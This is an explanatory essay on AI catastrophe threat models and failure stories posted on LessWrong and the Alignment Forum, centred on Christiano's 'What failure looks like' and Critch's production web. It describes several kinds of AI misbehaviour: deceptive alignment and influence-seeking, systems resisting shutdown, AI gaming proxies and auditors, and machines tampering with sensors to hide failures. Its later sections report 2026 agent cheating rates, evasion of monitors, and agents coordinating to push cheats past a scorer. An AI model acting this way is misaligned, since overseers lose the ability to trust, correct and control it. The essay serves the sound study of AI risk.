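# Threat-model and failure-story essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

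## What these essays are and where they appeared

Since 2019, some of the best-known accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe have appeared as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Most of their authors work on AI safety at AI companies, nonprofits or universities. Few of the posts report experiments. Each describes how AI systems that people might plausibly build could lead to an existential catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In a 2022 lecture, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a looser definition, which also includes outcomes that people survive: an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might do with it.

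### Threat models

Writers on the two forums call such an account a threat model, a term borrowed from computer security, where it describes what an attacker wants and can do. LessWrong's *Threat Models* page defines it loosely as a story of how a particular risk plays out, and credits a stricter version to Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. In his talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model, which covers how the dangerous system is built, and a risk model, which covers how it then causes catastrophe.

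Shah complained that people tended to explain either how a powerful AI would be built or what would go wrong, but not both. One example is the "utility maximiser", an imagined AI that always picks the action with the highest score on some fixed measure of outcomes. The risk model is clear enough, because power, survival and resources raise the score on almost any measure, so the system pursues them. But nobody had explained how engineers would come to build such a system, and Shah answered the question of how likely it was with a drawing of a shrug. People could easily propose remedies, such as a milder kind of maximising, limits on side effects, or learning the right measure from human behaviour, but they could not tell whether these would apply to real systems. Shah found the opposite gap for large language models, which learn by predicting text, and for systems that learn by trial and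 error for a reward. Both looked like plausible ways to reach powerful AI, but neither came with an account of what would go wrong.

Shah's own short example includes both a development model and a risk model. In the development model, engineers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks develop general skills. In the risk model, the world changes, for example because of a pandemic, and the system uses its general reasoning to adapt. It continues to have a large effect but no longer does what people want. Shah rated the development model as debatable but more likely than not. Researchers could address the risk model by inspecting the network to see which concepts it learned, searching for inputs that make it misbehave, or having it fall back on a safe routine when conditions look unfamiliar. The example is still thin as a threat model because it doesn't explain how a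 misbehaving system would cause extinction. Shah closed the talk by conceding that the field as a whole did not yet have compelling examples.

### The vocabulary

Many of the terms in these essays name ways training can go wrong, and a toy version of training makes them easier to follow. Shah describes one in *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of published threat models. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, θ. The toy version starts with random numbers and adds a small random change, δ. It keeps the change if the network with θ + δ does better on the training task than the network with θ, and discards it otherwise. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Real training methods are far more efficient, but Shah claims they have much the same safety properties, because they also amount to a search for programs that score well.

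Now suppose the search finds a program that plans. It generates possible plans, predicts the consequences of each, rates those consequences on some internal metric M and carries out the plan with the best rating. (No real network could do this exhaustively. Shah expects an approximation, and considers its form a key uncertainty.) The training loop compared only scores, without checking M, and many different metrics could have produced the same scores.

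Outer alignment means that the training objective, which defines what counts as "better", matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective rather than some other goal that happened to score well. Intent alignment means that the finished system is trying to do what its operators want. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, and it can try to do terrible things if its operators want them.

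Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Threat Model Literature Review* cites examples from the researcher Richard Ngo: a model trained to make money might manipulate a market illegally, and a model trained on human approval might play down evidence of its own mistakes. In such cases the objective itself rewards the bad behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is sound. A system that did well in training keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Shah's pandemic example is close to this. More tests on familiar tasks would not expose the fault, because the intended goal and the learned one lead to the same actions there.

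Power-seeking means gaining resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises Carlsmith's version of the argument, which is roughly that power gives a system more options, and a system that plans in pursuit of a flawed objective will usually reach it more easily with more options. By default, then, we should expect a system that misbehaves in pursuit of a flawed goal to seek power as well. The argument depends on the system planning and understanding what power over people would do for it, so it doesn't cover a flawed spam filter, which does neither.

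A system is deceptively aligned when it behaves well in training to serve some other goal it holds. A system with little influence can often gain more by pleasing its overseers, so a deceptive system and an honest one may behave alike in tests. This kind of deception requires situational awareness, the essays' term for a system knowing that it is a trained model, how its training works and what its human evaluators look for.

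Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be fast, taking perhaps days or weeks, or slow, taking years. Much of the argument in the essays depends on this speed, because a slow takeoff would probably bring smaller accidents first and leave some time to react to them, while a fast one could leave no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

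### Three forms

A failure story is a threat model told as a sequence of events in an imagined future. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) did much to establish the form. Readers can follow the sequence and identify the step that looks weak. *Threat Model Literature Review*, for instance, asks why governments in one of Christiano's stories would not simply require that humans keep making military decisions. But each detail that makes a story vivid also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, and a story alone doesn't show how likely something broadly similar is.

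Other essays argue from stated premises. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith breaks the case for worry into six claims, assigns each a probability and multiplies them. Someone who disagrees can say which probability is too high and by how much, though the result depends heavily on whether these are the right claims to multiply. Ajeya Cotra's long 2022 essay also states its assumptions at the start, but it is partly a story that follows an imaginary system called Alex through training and release.

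Numbered lists of reasons for failure are rarer. The famous example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability or more. The items in such a list need not happen in any order or add up to a proof. Critics find a list hard to answer as a whole because rebutting one item does not rebut the others.

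### The two forums

LessWrong is the older and broader site. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, started it in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. According to the site's *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives for starting it was that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Anyone may open an account and write on almost any topic. Moderators read each newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live, hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard, and put rejected submissions on a public page without the username. In 2026 the site's team announced a new rule in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that requires writers to put language model output in marked blocks.

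The Alignment Forum is for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, dates the launch to 29 October 2018, after a test version that July. The LessWrong team built and runs the site, which shares its code and database with LessWrong but has much narrower posting rights. The forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review and can promote other people's work to the forum. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership. Everyone else can submit a post and wait, possibly several days, for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes it. The FAQ's rule of thumb is that anything one would bring up at a research workshop or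 with a colleague in the lab belongs on the forum, which is a much lower threshold than a journal's and suits half-finished arguments.

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where people who are not Alignment Forum members can comment. An essay can therefore draw public replies from both specialists and strangers. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, users with enough standing can delete comments on their own posts and ban particular people from commenting there, though readers can look up deletions and bans in a public log.

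That standing comes from karma, the running total of votes on a user's writing. Readers can vote posts and comments up or down, and can vote strongly. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so a post's score usually exceeds the number of people who voted on it. The FAQ encourages people to upvote to mean "I want to see more of this". High karma therefore shows that established users valued a post, though they may not have believed it. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, which posts lacked when the moderators wrote the guide. New posts with high karma stay near the top of the front page for longer. Moderators also pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half of the subscribers typically open the email.

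Many authors open with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and how much work went into the post. The post might be a quick guess or the result of months of study. The habit fits a site where newcomers learn to write "a 1% chance or lower" instead of "extremely unlikely". It lets people publish early drafts of an argument without claiming more confidence than they have. But no one checks the notes, and other people can quote a post without them.

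A later section discusses whether comments and votes can substitute for peer review. Both depend on able people reading each other's work. In November, DirectedEvolution (2026) argued in *No comment* that LessWrong's top authors now comment on each other's posts less than they used to. That is one long-time user's impression from looking back through old threads.

### The yearly review

LessWrong's users review older posts once a year because votes in the first days after publication reward novelty. LessWrong describes this Annual Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". The first review began in late 2019 and covered posts from 2018. Every post is between one and two years old when users review it.

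For two weeks users cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Over the next month, people discuss the posts and write reviews explaining what a post helped them understand, what it got wrong and what they have learned since. Posts with at least one written review go on to a final vote, which lasts about two weeks. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula n(n + 1)/2, where n is the vote's strength. The 500 points are enough for eleven votes at strength 9 or 500 at strength 1.

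The most recent round covered 2024 and finished in February 2026. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 671 |
| Reviewed at least once, with a positive vote total | 196 |
| Chosen for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 |

Only 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, with the votes of high-karma users again counting for more, so the outcome is the considered opinion of a few hundred regulars. Threat-model essays have done well with them. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023), for example, lists *AGI Ruin* first in the nomination votes for its year.

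The post that opened the 2024 round, *Are we full of bullshit?*, argues that the site needs a review process because most questions its users care about can't be settled by a quick experiment. Even when people do run experiments on AI models, the post says, it is unclear how much the results reveal about whether and how AI will kill everyone. One commenter objected that the review is poorly designed for catching errors, since it looks for the best posts and doesn't try to find popular ones that turned out to be false. Another noted that anyone who writes the first review of a bad post, even a scathing one, helps it reach the final vote. Defenders replied that it is easy to list popular but discredited posts by taking those with high karma and removing the ones that did well in the review. However, users may have forgotten some of the remaining posts rather than rejected them. A critical review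 with enough upvotes does stay on display wherever the site later features the post.

### The picture before 2019

The forum essays' two most relevant predecessors in print are Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", from a 2008 book on global catastrophes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) includes both. They belong to a period in which, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, people reasoned about AI using decision theory and pictured it as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from below human ability to far above it with little warning. Bostrom added that the first system to do this could gain a decisive lead over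 everyone else, and that it might behave well while weak and turn on its makers once it was strong enough to win. He also discussed slower takeoffs and worlds with many competing AIs, but the lasting picture was of a single machine with a badly chosen goal suddenly taking over. In Shah's terms, that picture had a vivid risk model but hardly any development model, since neither author could say much about how engineers would build the machine. Christiano posted *What failure looks like* as an alternative to it on 17 March 2019, less than five months after the Alignment Forum's launch.

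## "What failure looks like": Christiano's account of gradual failure

*What failure looks like* describes how AI could go wrong in a world where companies, governments and armies already use it throughout society, progress takes years, and nobody has solved intent alignment. Christiano thinks failure will probably look like this rather than the familiar picture of sudden takeover by a single machine. Part I, "going out with a whimper", describes a slow loss of control that comes from pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Part II, "going out with a bang", describes AI systems that seek influence, and a sudden breakdown once society depends on them. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar picture, with the same problems occurring inside one AI lab.

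### Getting what you measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works. But if they want to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, no quick result shows whether they succeeded, so they have to understand the question rather than rely on trial and error. Christiano thinks institutions already tend to pursue goals they can measure quickly, and that machine learning will make this worse because it can test far more strategies than people can.

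One of the pairs of goals in *What failure looks like* is reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. Christiano gives only the beginning and the end of that case, but his general argument supplies the stages in between. Suppose a city has C crimes in a month and victims report a share r of them. The police see only the number of reports, R:

R = r × C

If 1,000 crimes occur and half are reported, R is 500. The police can halve R by preventing 500 crimes, or by making reporting so unpleasant that only a quarter of victims do it, which leaves crime unchanged. Training a system only to reduce R doesn't favor prevention, so the system will tend towards whichever route is easier.

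At first, people notice when a system improves a measure without serving its purpose. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson imagined a system that reduces crime reports by making the report form longer. People soon see why reports have fallen, so officials shorten the form and perhaps add a survey asking residents whether they feel safe. Christiano calls this improving the proxy, the measurable stand-in for what people really want. But the survey is also a proxy, and a system can improve the results by hiding police failures from the public. In Christiano's version, law enforcement ends up suppressing complaints and manipulating or coercing citizens.

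Each patch removes a trick that people understood and leaves the ones that are harder to spot. Eventually nobody can follow the system well enough to design the next patch, so the city automates that job too. Somebody must then score the automated auditor on something measurable, such as how much residents say they trust its audits, and the auditor ends up with the same fault as the original system. By this time a serious reform would also lower the scores of many other automated systems, and Christiano expects their combined efforts to work against it.

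There may never be a day when everyone agrees that policing has failed. Reported crime is low, residents say they feel safe, and for a while people really do get richer. Many vaguely sense that something is wrong, but their campaigns for reform are poorly targeted. Informed people can disagree in good faith about whether the automated system's purposes are any worse than those of corrupt officials. A country that slows automation falls behind economically and militarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* later made a related argument at much greater length.

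Several readers doubted that patching would fail. In the comments, Hobson argued that a system learning by trial and error would cause repeated public scandals before it found a trick nobody noticed, and that the resulting mistrust would slow its spread. Shah expected people to solve Part I more or less by default, because they could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations already chase easy measures, and asked why advanced AI should make this worse when a generally intelligent system could also pursue hard-to-measure goals. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of a few techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". He agreed that AI need not always favour easy measures, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

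Baumann's objection seems right about AI in general, so Part I depends on a forecast about how developers will train and oversee AI systems. Part I applies if developers keep training systems against checks they can run easily, and if oversight improves more slowly than the systems it oversees.

### Systems that seek influence

In Part I, AI systems pursue the measures people gave them, so the main failure is in outer alignment. In Part II, inner alignment fails, which leads to power-seeking. As in Shah's toy version of training, the search keeps whichever policies, or ways of choosing actions, score well. Once the policies include a detailed understanding of the world, some may aim at influence. *What failure looks like* rests on the observation that these policies would also score well, because performing well leads people to give them more work and power. People therefore can't use the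 score to distinguish them from policies that simply aim to do the job.

Erich Grunewald, a later reader, thought this sounded circular. He asked why training would favour a policy for the influence it gains when training selects only on the score. Christiano answered with the example of a competent system whose very long-run goal is to make paperclips. The system works out that it must score well now to make paperclips later, so it does, and training keeps it. Training doesn't reward the goal itself, but it doesn't select against the goal either, because the system still scores well.

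Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He is reassured that training changes successful policies gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right goal early on, when a policy would be too crude to score well by seeking influence. He partly takes this back because, if a more capable system still has an imperfect grasp of the goal, a slight increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp would.

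Overall, he thinks influence-seeking is very plausible "by default". He also thinks it is possible, though less likely, that influence-seeking would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, suggested as a further reason for "careful optimism" that scheming for influence may take more computation than simply doing the task, so a training process that penalises computation might suppress some of it.

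Testing for good behaviour doesn't eliminate influence-seeking, and can make it worse. Suppose the city gives more policing work to whichever system treats people best during inspections. A considerate system does well, but so does a deceptively aligned one that has worked out what inspectors look for. Behaving well under inspection is then the best way for a system to gain power. Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and notes that they work only while the suppressor understands something the influence-seeker doesn't. If the influence-seekers are more sophisticated than people, the immune system must be automated too, and is then subject to the same selection pressure.

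Early on, influence-seekers mostly make themselves useful. Now and then one fails dramatically. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or an automated police system starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People broadly understand the danger but can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive.

Then society passes a point at which it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Before this, an influence-seeking system that misbehaved would lose its position, but now it can expect to hold power in whatever follows the collapse. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since recovery first becomes impossible when society is already weak. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. Others then face conditions unlike any in their training and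 fail as well, while frightened people make further mistakes. Ordinary disasters can also unfold this way, but this one leaves the survivors sharing the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably can't remove.

He also allows for a quieter version, in which generals find that the automated army ignores an order and that their attempts to respond depend on the same machinery. Christiano adds that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. His argument rests on the general claim that things will go badly if training routinely produces influence-seekers and people can't weed them out.

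Christiano also says near the top of *What failure looks like* that none of its concerns are new. Readers recognized some of them from earlier work. The user niplav wanted a link to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Daniel Kokotajlo matched Part II step by step to Bostrom's account of an AI turning on its makers. Christiano's main addition was to set Bostrom's scenario in a world of many ordinary, useful systems, where no single machine needs a decisive lead.

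### What readers disputed

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected in the thread that Christiano's wording led readers to think robot armies would not seize control. He cited a Vox article that described Part I as humans becoming irrelevant rather than extinct and took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. He argued that any effective army would by then be robotic, so a conflict with AI systems would involve military force that humans couldn't overcome.

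Christiano largely agreed about Part II. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" understated the end state. But he expected failure to come before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because easier routes would become available sooner. If people pictured only such a war, they might wrongly conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem.

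Christiano was less willing to concede on Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that really avoided killing people, for instance by training them to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Those videos would still look fine when humans lost control. Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier writing, in which an AI trained in much this way tampers with the cameras. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so this kind of failure would come late.

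Christiano also conceded that Part I is "misleading" about timing, and named its final sentence, about human values surviving as a minor force among the stars, as the worst example. He expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technology, so the gradual loss of control might take very little calendar time, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. If the world of 2050 is unrecognisable, he wrote, nobody will much care what happened in 2048. He described the gradual stage because he thought it was the last period in which people could still change the outcome.

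Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, thought a single vivid story might persuade readers that it was the only danger. Dai listed five others, including AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone "effectively insane", and an economy whose AI systems merge until one of them controls it. Christiano thought the merging economy and the old picture of sudden takeover would make his own scenario worse, and that the other three were separate problems, since he was describing only what happens if intent alignment fails. Dai found this division odd, because mass manipulation looked like an extreme case of Part I and the merging economy looked like a separate problem. Limiting the essay to that case is reasonable, but Christiano states the limit in only one sentence of the introduction, which Dai missed at first.

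Richard Ngo questioned why the systems with the most influence would want a catastrophe, given that they had the most to lose. He expected them to police one another. He noted that every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Christiano did not reply to this in the thread, but Dai suggested that a system might expect humans to band together eventually and take back what they had lost, or might see a chance to seize human resources in the confusion. Dai added that such failures don't require much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at around the same time. Ngo thought the answer depended on details such as how much power each system held and what share of the systems were aligned. He later reread the essay and found the examples "all very vague", with no account of what the failing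 systems would do or which shocks would be beyond recovery, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario.

That criticism still seems fair. The crime example is specific only if the reader supplies the stages, and Part II never explains what control of the army, the power grid or the banks would add to the danger. Because the essay is vague, readers can easily apply it to many later events but would struggle to refute it with any of them.

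### The misreading of Part I

In July 2020, Ben Pace of the LessWrong team published a summary that cut the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth. Pace renamed the two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action". Some readers objected that the second label suggested human enemies deploying AI, when the essay is about developers who accidentally train hostile AI.

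The discussion also made clear that Part I involves agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals. People tend to assume that agents appear only in Part II, because the systems in Part I pursue simple measures and so bring to mind narrow tools such as an advertising algorithm. But an automated police force that suppresses complaints and defeats reforms has to plan and to understand the people it manipulates. Christiano later described the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered the main way the problem gets locked in. This matters for choosing what to work on. Better statistics and consumer protection might be enough to deal with narrow tools, but if Part I involves capable agents, a patch has to hold up against systems that are looking for a way around it.

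Christiano presented neither ending as the likely future, and said in the thread that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy close to 100% of its value. Together, these figures are equivalent to roughly a 10% to 20% chance of complete failure, or a larger chance of partial failures.

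### How the essay looks in 2026

By 2026 several organisations were measuring how often AI agents satisfy a check while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one such run. An agent assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

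By early December 2026, Gray Swan had published cheating rates for 20 models. The table shows six of them. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
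| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures support the first stage of Part I. Several commercial models follow the literal wording of a task while defeating its purpose, some in more than half of runs. The later stages remain untested, because the people running the scenarios could still recognise the cheating and no institution depended on the result. The low rates of the best-performing models are harder to interpret. Christiano expected patches to work for a while, so a model that rarely cheats fits his early stages as well as it fits Hobson's more hopeful view. The cheating rate is also a proxy, and training could lower it by producing agents that cheat in ways the test misses. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but a low rate alone can't rule out undetected cheating.

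People have already begun to automate the checking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read agents' reasoning and actions and flag any step that breaks the rules. Its staff compared the monitor's verdicts with examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. They treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. Humans can still check the monitor's work, but in Christiano's story they can no longer do this kind of checking by the time things turn bad.

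*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens after someone catches a cheat, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Patching looks harder as a result, because a cheat can spread even after a reviewer rejects it. The experiments also show how a large number of systems could fail together without planning to, although these agents were copying a shortcut and nothing in the results shows that any of them wanted influence.

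In Part II, Christiano also feared that society might not respond until it had a clear warning shot, a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. He added that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in the wider episode and put days of work into getting the test's scorer to accept cheats.

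Many observers treated this as a warning shot, including Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), so Christiano's worry that none would come has not come true so far. His conditional claim remains untested because its condition, that people become good at stopping small failures, had not been met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It is also not yet clear whether the warning shot will lead to an adequate response. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this might be the last warning of its kind.

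The break-in is weaker evidence for the rest of Part II. The agents were trying to get a cheat past a scorer, which is specification gaming and belongs to Part I. Nothing in this account shows that they had hidden a lasting desire for influence throughout training. The episode does bear on Ngo's doubt about coordination, because agents in separate test environments worked together without anyone arranging it. But they were one company's agents, working on similar tasks with no established position to lose, whereas Ngo was asking about powerful systems that already had a great deal to protect.

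Christiano wrote that there is no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the proxy at all. An Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, bears on this connection between the two parts. In the study, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Hobbhahn's alternative

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used to treat as the default a version of Christiano's story in which AI systems start scheming against their overseers much earlier. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) replaces it with a messier story. Hobbhahn considers this the middle case among the catastrophes imagined, and allows that the future could also go well. Like Christiano, Hobbhahn does not claim to be saying anything new.

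In Hobbhahn's scenario, developers can align AI that transforms the economy well enough to make it hugely valuable, but they don't know how to align the superintelligence that follows six months to three years later. Agents regularly deceive their users and try to switch off the safeguards that slow them down. People keep using them because each failure is too small to outweigh the benefits. Developers say that this sometimes happens, but that the systems are also very good at coding. The Gray Swan figures suggest that the market does tolerate a fair amount of cheating.

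Hobbhahn describes a "powder keg" in which at least three companies are within six months of one another, governments fear falling behind, and every danger grows at once. It could be set off by a war between states, an attack by a malicious group or country, a company or country that becomes powerful enough to seize control, or an AI that nobody controls. Each actor behaves understandably given its incentives, and each can blame another. Stories from 2021 about a "production web" of automated companies had already described failure with no single culprit.

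Only the last of Hobbhahn's sparks requires an AI that disobeys. In Christiano's story, solving one problem, intent alignment, would avoid both endings. In Hobbhahn's story, people could solve it and still have a war or a coup, which is close to what Dai had said in 2019. Hobbhahn finds this unsatisfying because a researcher can't identify the decisive event and work backwards from it. If timelines are short, the essay recommends that more safety researchers switch to "triage mode" and be sceptical of any project without a clear route to making a difference within a year.

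## Failure without a single culprit: the production web stories of 2021

The production web comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, posted on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" describes a future with several powerful actors instead of one. Critch wanted to show how AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. Christiano had written a similar story a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it, which he did a week later as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. The two imagined worlds are much alike, but Critch and Christiano argued at length in the comments about what had gone wrong in them.

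### An economy that stops needing people

In the first version of Critch's story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff and settle some disputes. Companies that keep relying on human decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

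The mostly automated companies make deals faster than the others and begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities link up with factories whose robots can build almost anything, forming a "production web" that can operate without any outside company. One member adapts the assistant to do software engineering, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages.

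At first people have few complaints, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its member companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Lawyers can't show that anyone has been harmed, since the test in competition law is mainly whether consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just appeasing them. Each firm roughly maximises production in its industry, but its real objective is an opaque set of numbers left over from the training of the early assistants.

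Eventually everyone agrees that these objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the factories for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

### The same ending with different actors

Critch retells the story three times, changing who does what.

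| Version | What AI automates first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | Firms abandon the banks, and regulators can't follow the money |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | The same |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Some banks automate. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones give in or fall behind |
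| Flash economy | Bargaining, by software organisations that trade in a new digital currency | Some officials worry, but they act slowly because the public is delighted |

The flash economy story moves fastest. Dozens of the software organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One of them builds free houses, and homeowners who might have objected to falling prices receive free cars and yachts. In the second year, factories that build more factories start to cover the Earth.

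Critch calls what these versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it gets back on course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because the outcome doesn't depend much on who carries out each step. The everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to stop one member from going.

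In the production web, a firm that holds back on automation loses business to one that doesn't, so shutting down or reforming a single firm mostly changes which firm automates next. Critch therefore thinks we could predict that automation will displace people without knowing whether managers or programmers will be replaced first. The story also suggests two kinds of remedy. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, or governments and companies could reduce the competitive pressure. Critch considers both valuable and "arguably necessary", and adds that some robust processes, which don't depend on any single participant, are good, such as a market in which regulators compete to find ways of controlling AI.

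In another of Critch's examples, which involves war rather than trade, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation if attacked. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, officials with public orders to retaliate believe a false alarm. Better detectors would make this war less likely, and so would countries relying less on threats.

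Critch's post credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the idea of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and comes to disregard their values. A commenter pointed to Philip K. Dick's 1955 short story "Autofac" as another precedent. Critch himself emphasized how little the identity of the actors matters.

However, four stories with the same ending can't show that the ending is robust, because Critch wrote all four. One later reviewer, who asks everyone they mentor to read the post, still wasn't convinced that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated ones. If enough companies and customers behave this way, competition is weaker than the stories require.

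### Christiano's version: oversight that people keep repairing

Christiano's world also has automated factories and a race that nobody wants to lose, mainly between the United States and China. But its people respond sensibly. They judge the machines' plans directly while they can still follow what the machines are doing. As factories, investments and weapons become too complicated to understand, people judge by results instead, such as whether shareholders get their money, the products sell, and cities survive in war games.

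Christiano describes three early failures. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance looks healthy until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that don't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the city's communications to make everything look fine.

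All three have straightforward fixes. Developers penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light later, score the factory on corrected audits, and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn to make things look good next year, after an investigation, as well as today. People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one shows up on a hundred others. When anonymous drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules and surveillance make the streets safe again by making attacks traceable to someone responsible.

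But each fix only gives the systems a better measure to satisfy. Eventually machines build the sensors, and people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another machine. People train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and people can no longer tell which are real. Any failure that would show up on camera also shows up in the forecasts, so the systems avoid it, and the only failures left are those the cameras miss. In the end machines disable or destroy the sensors, seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

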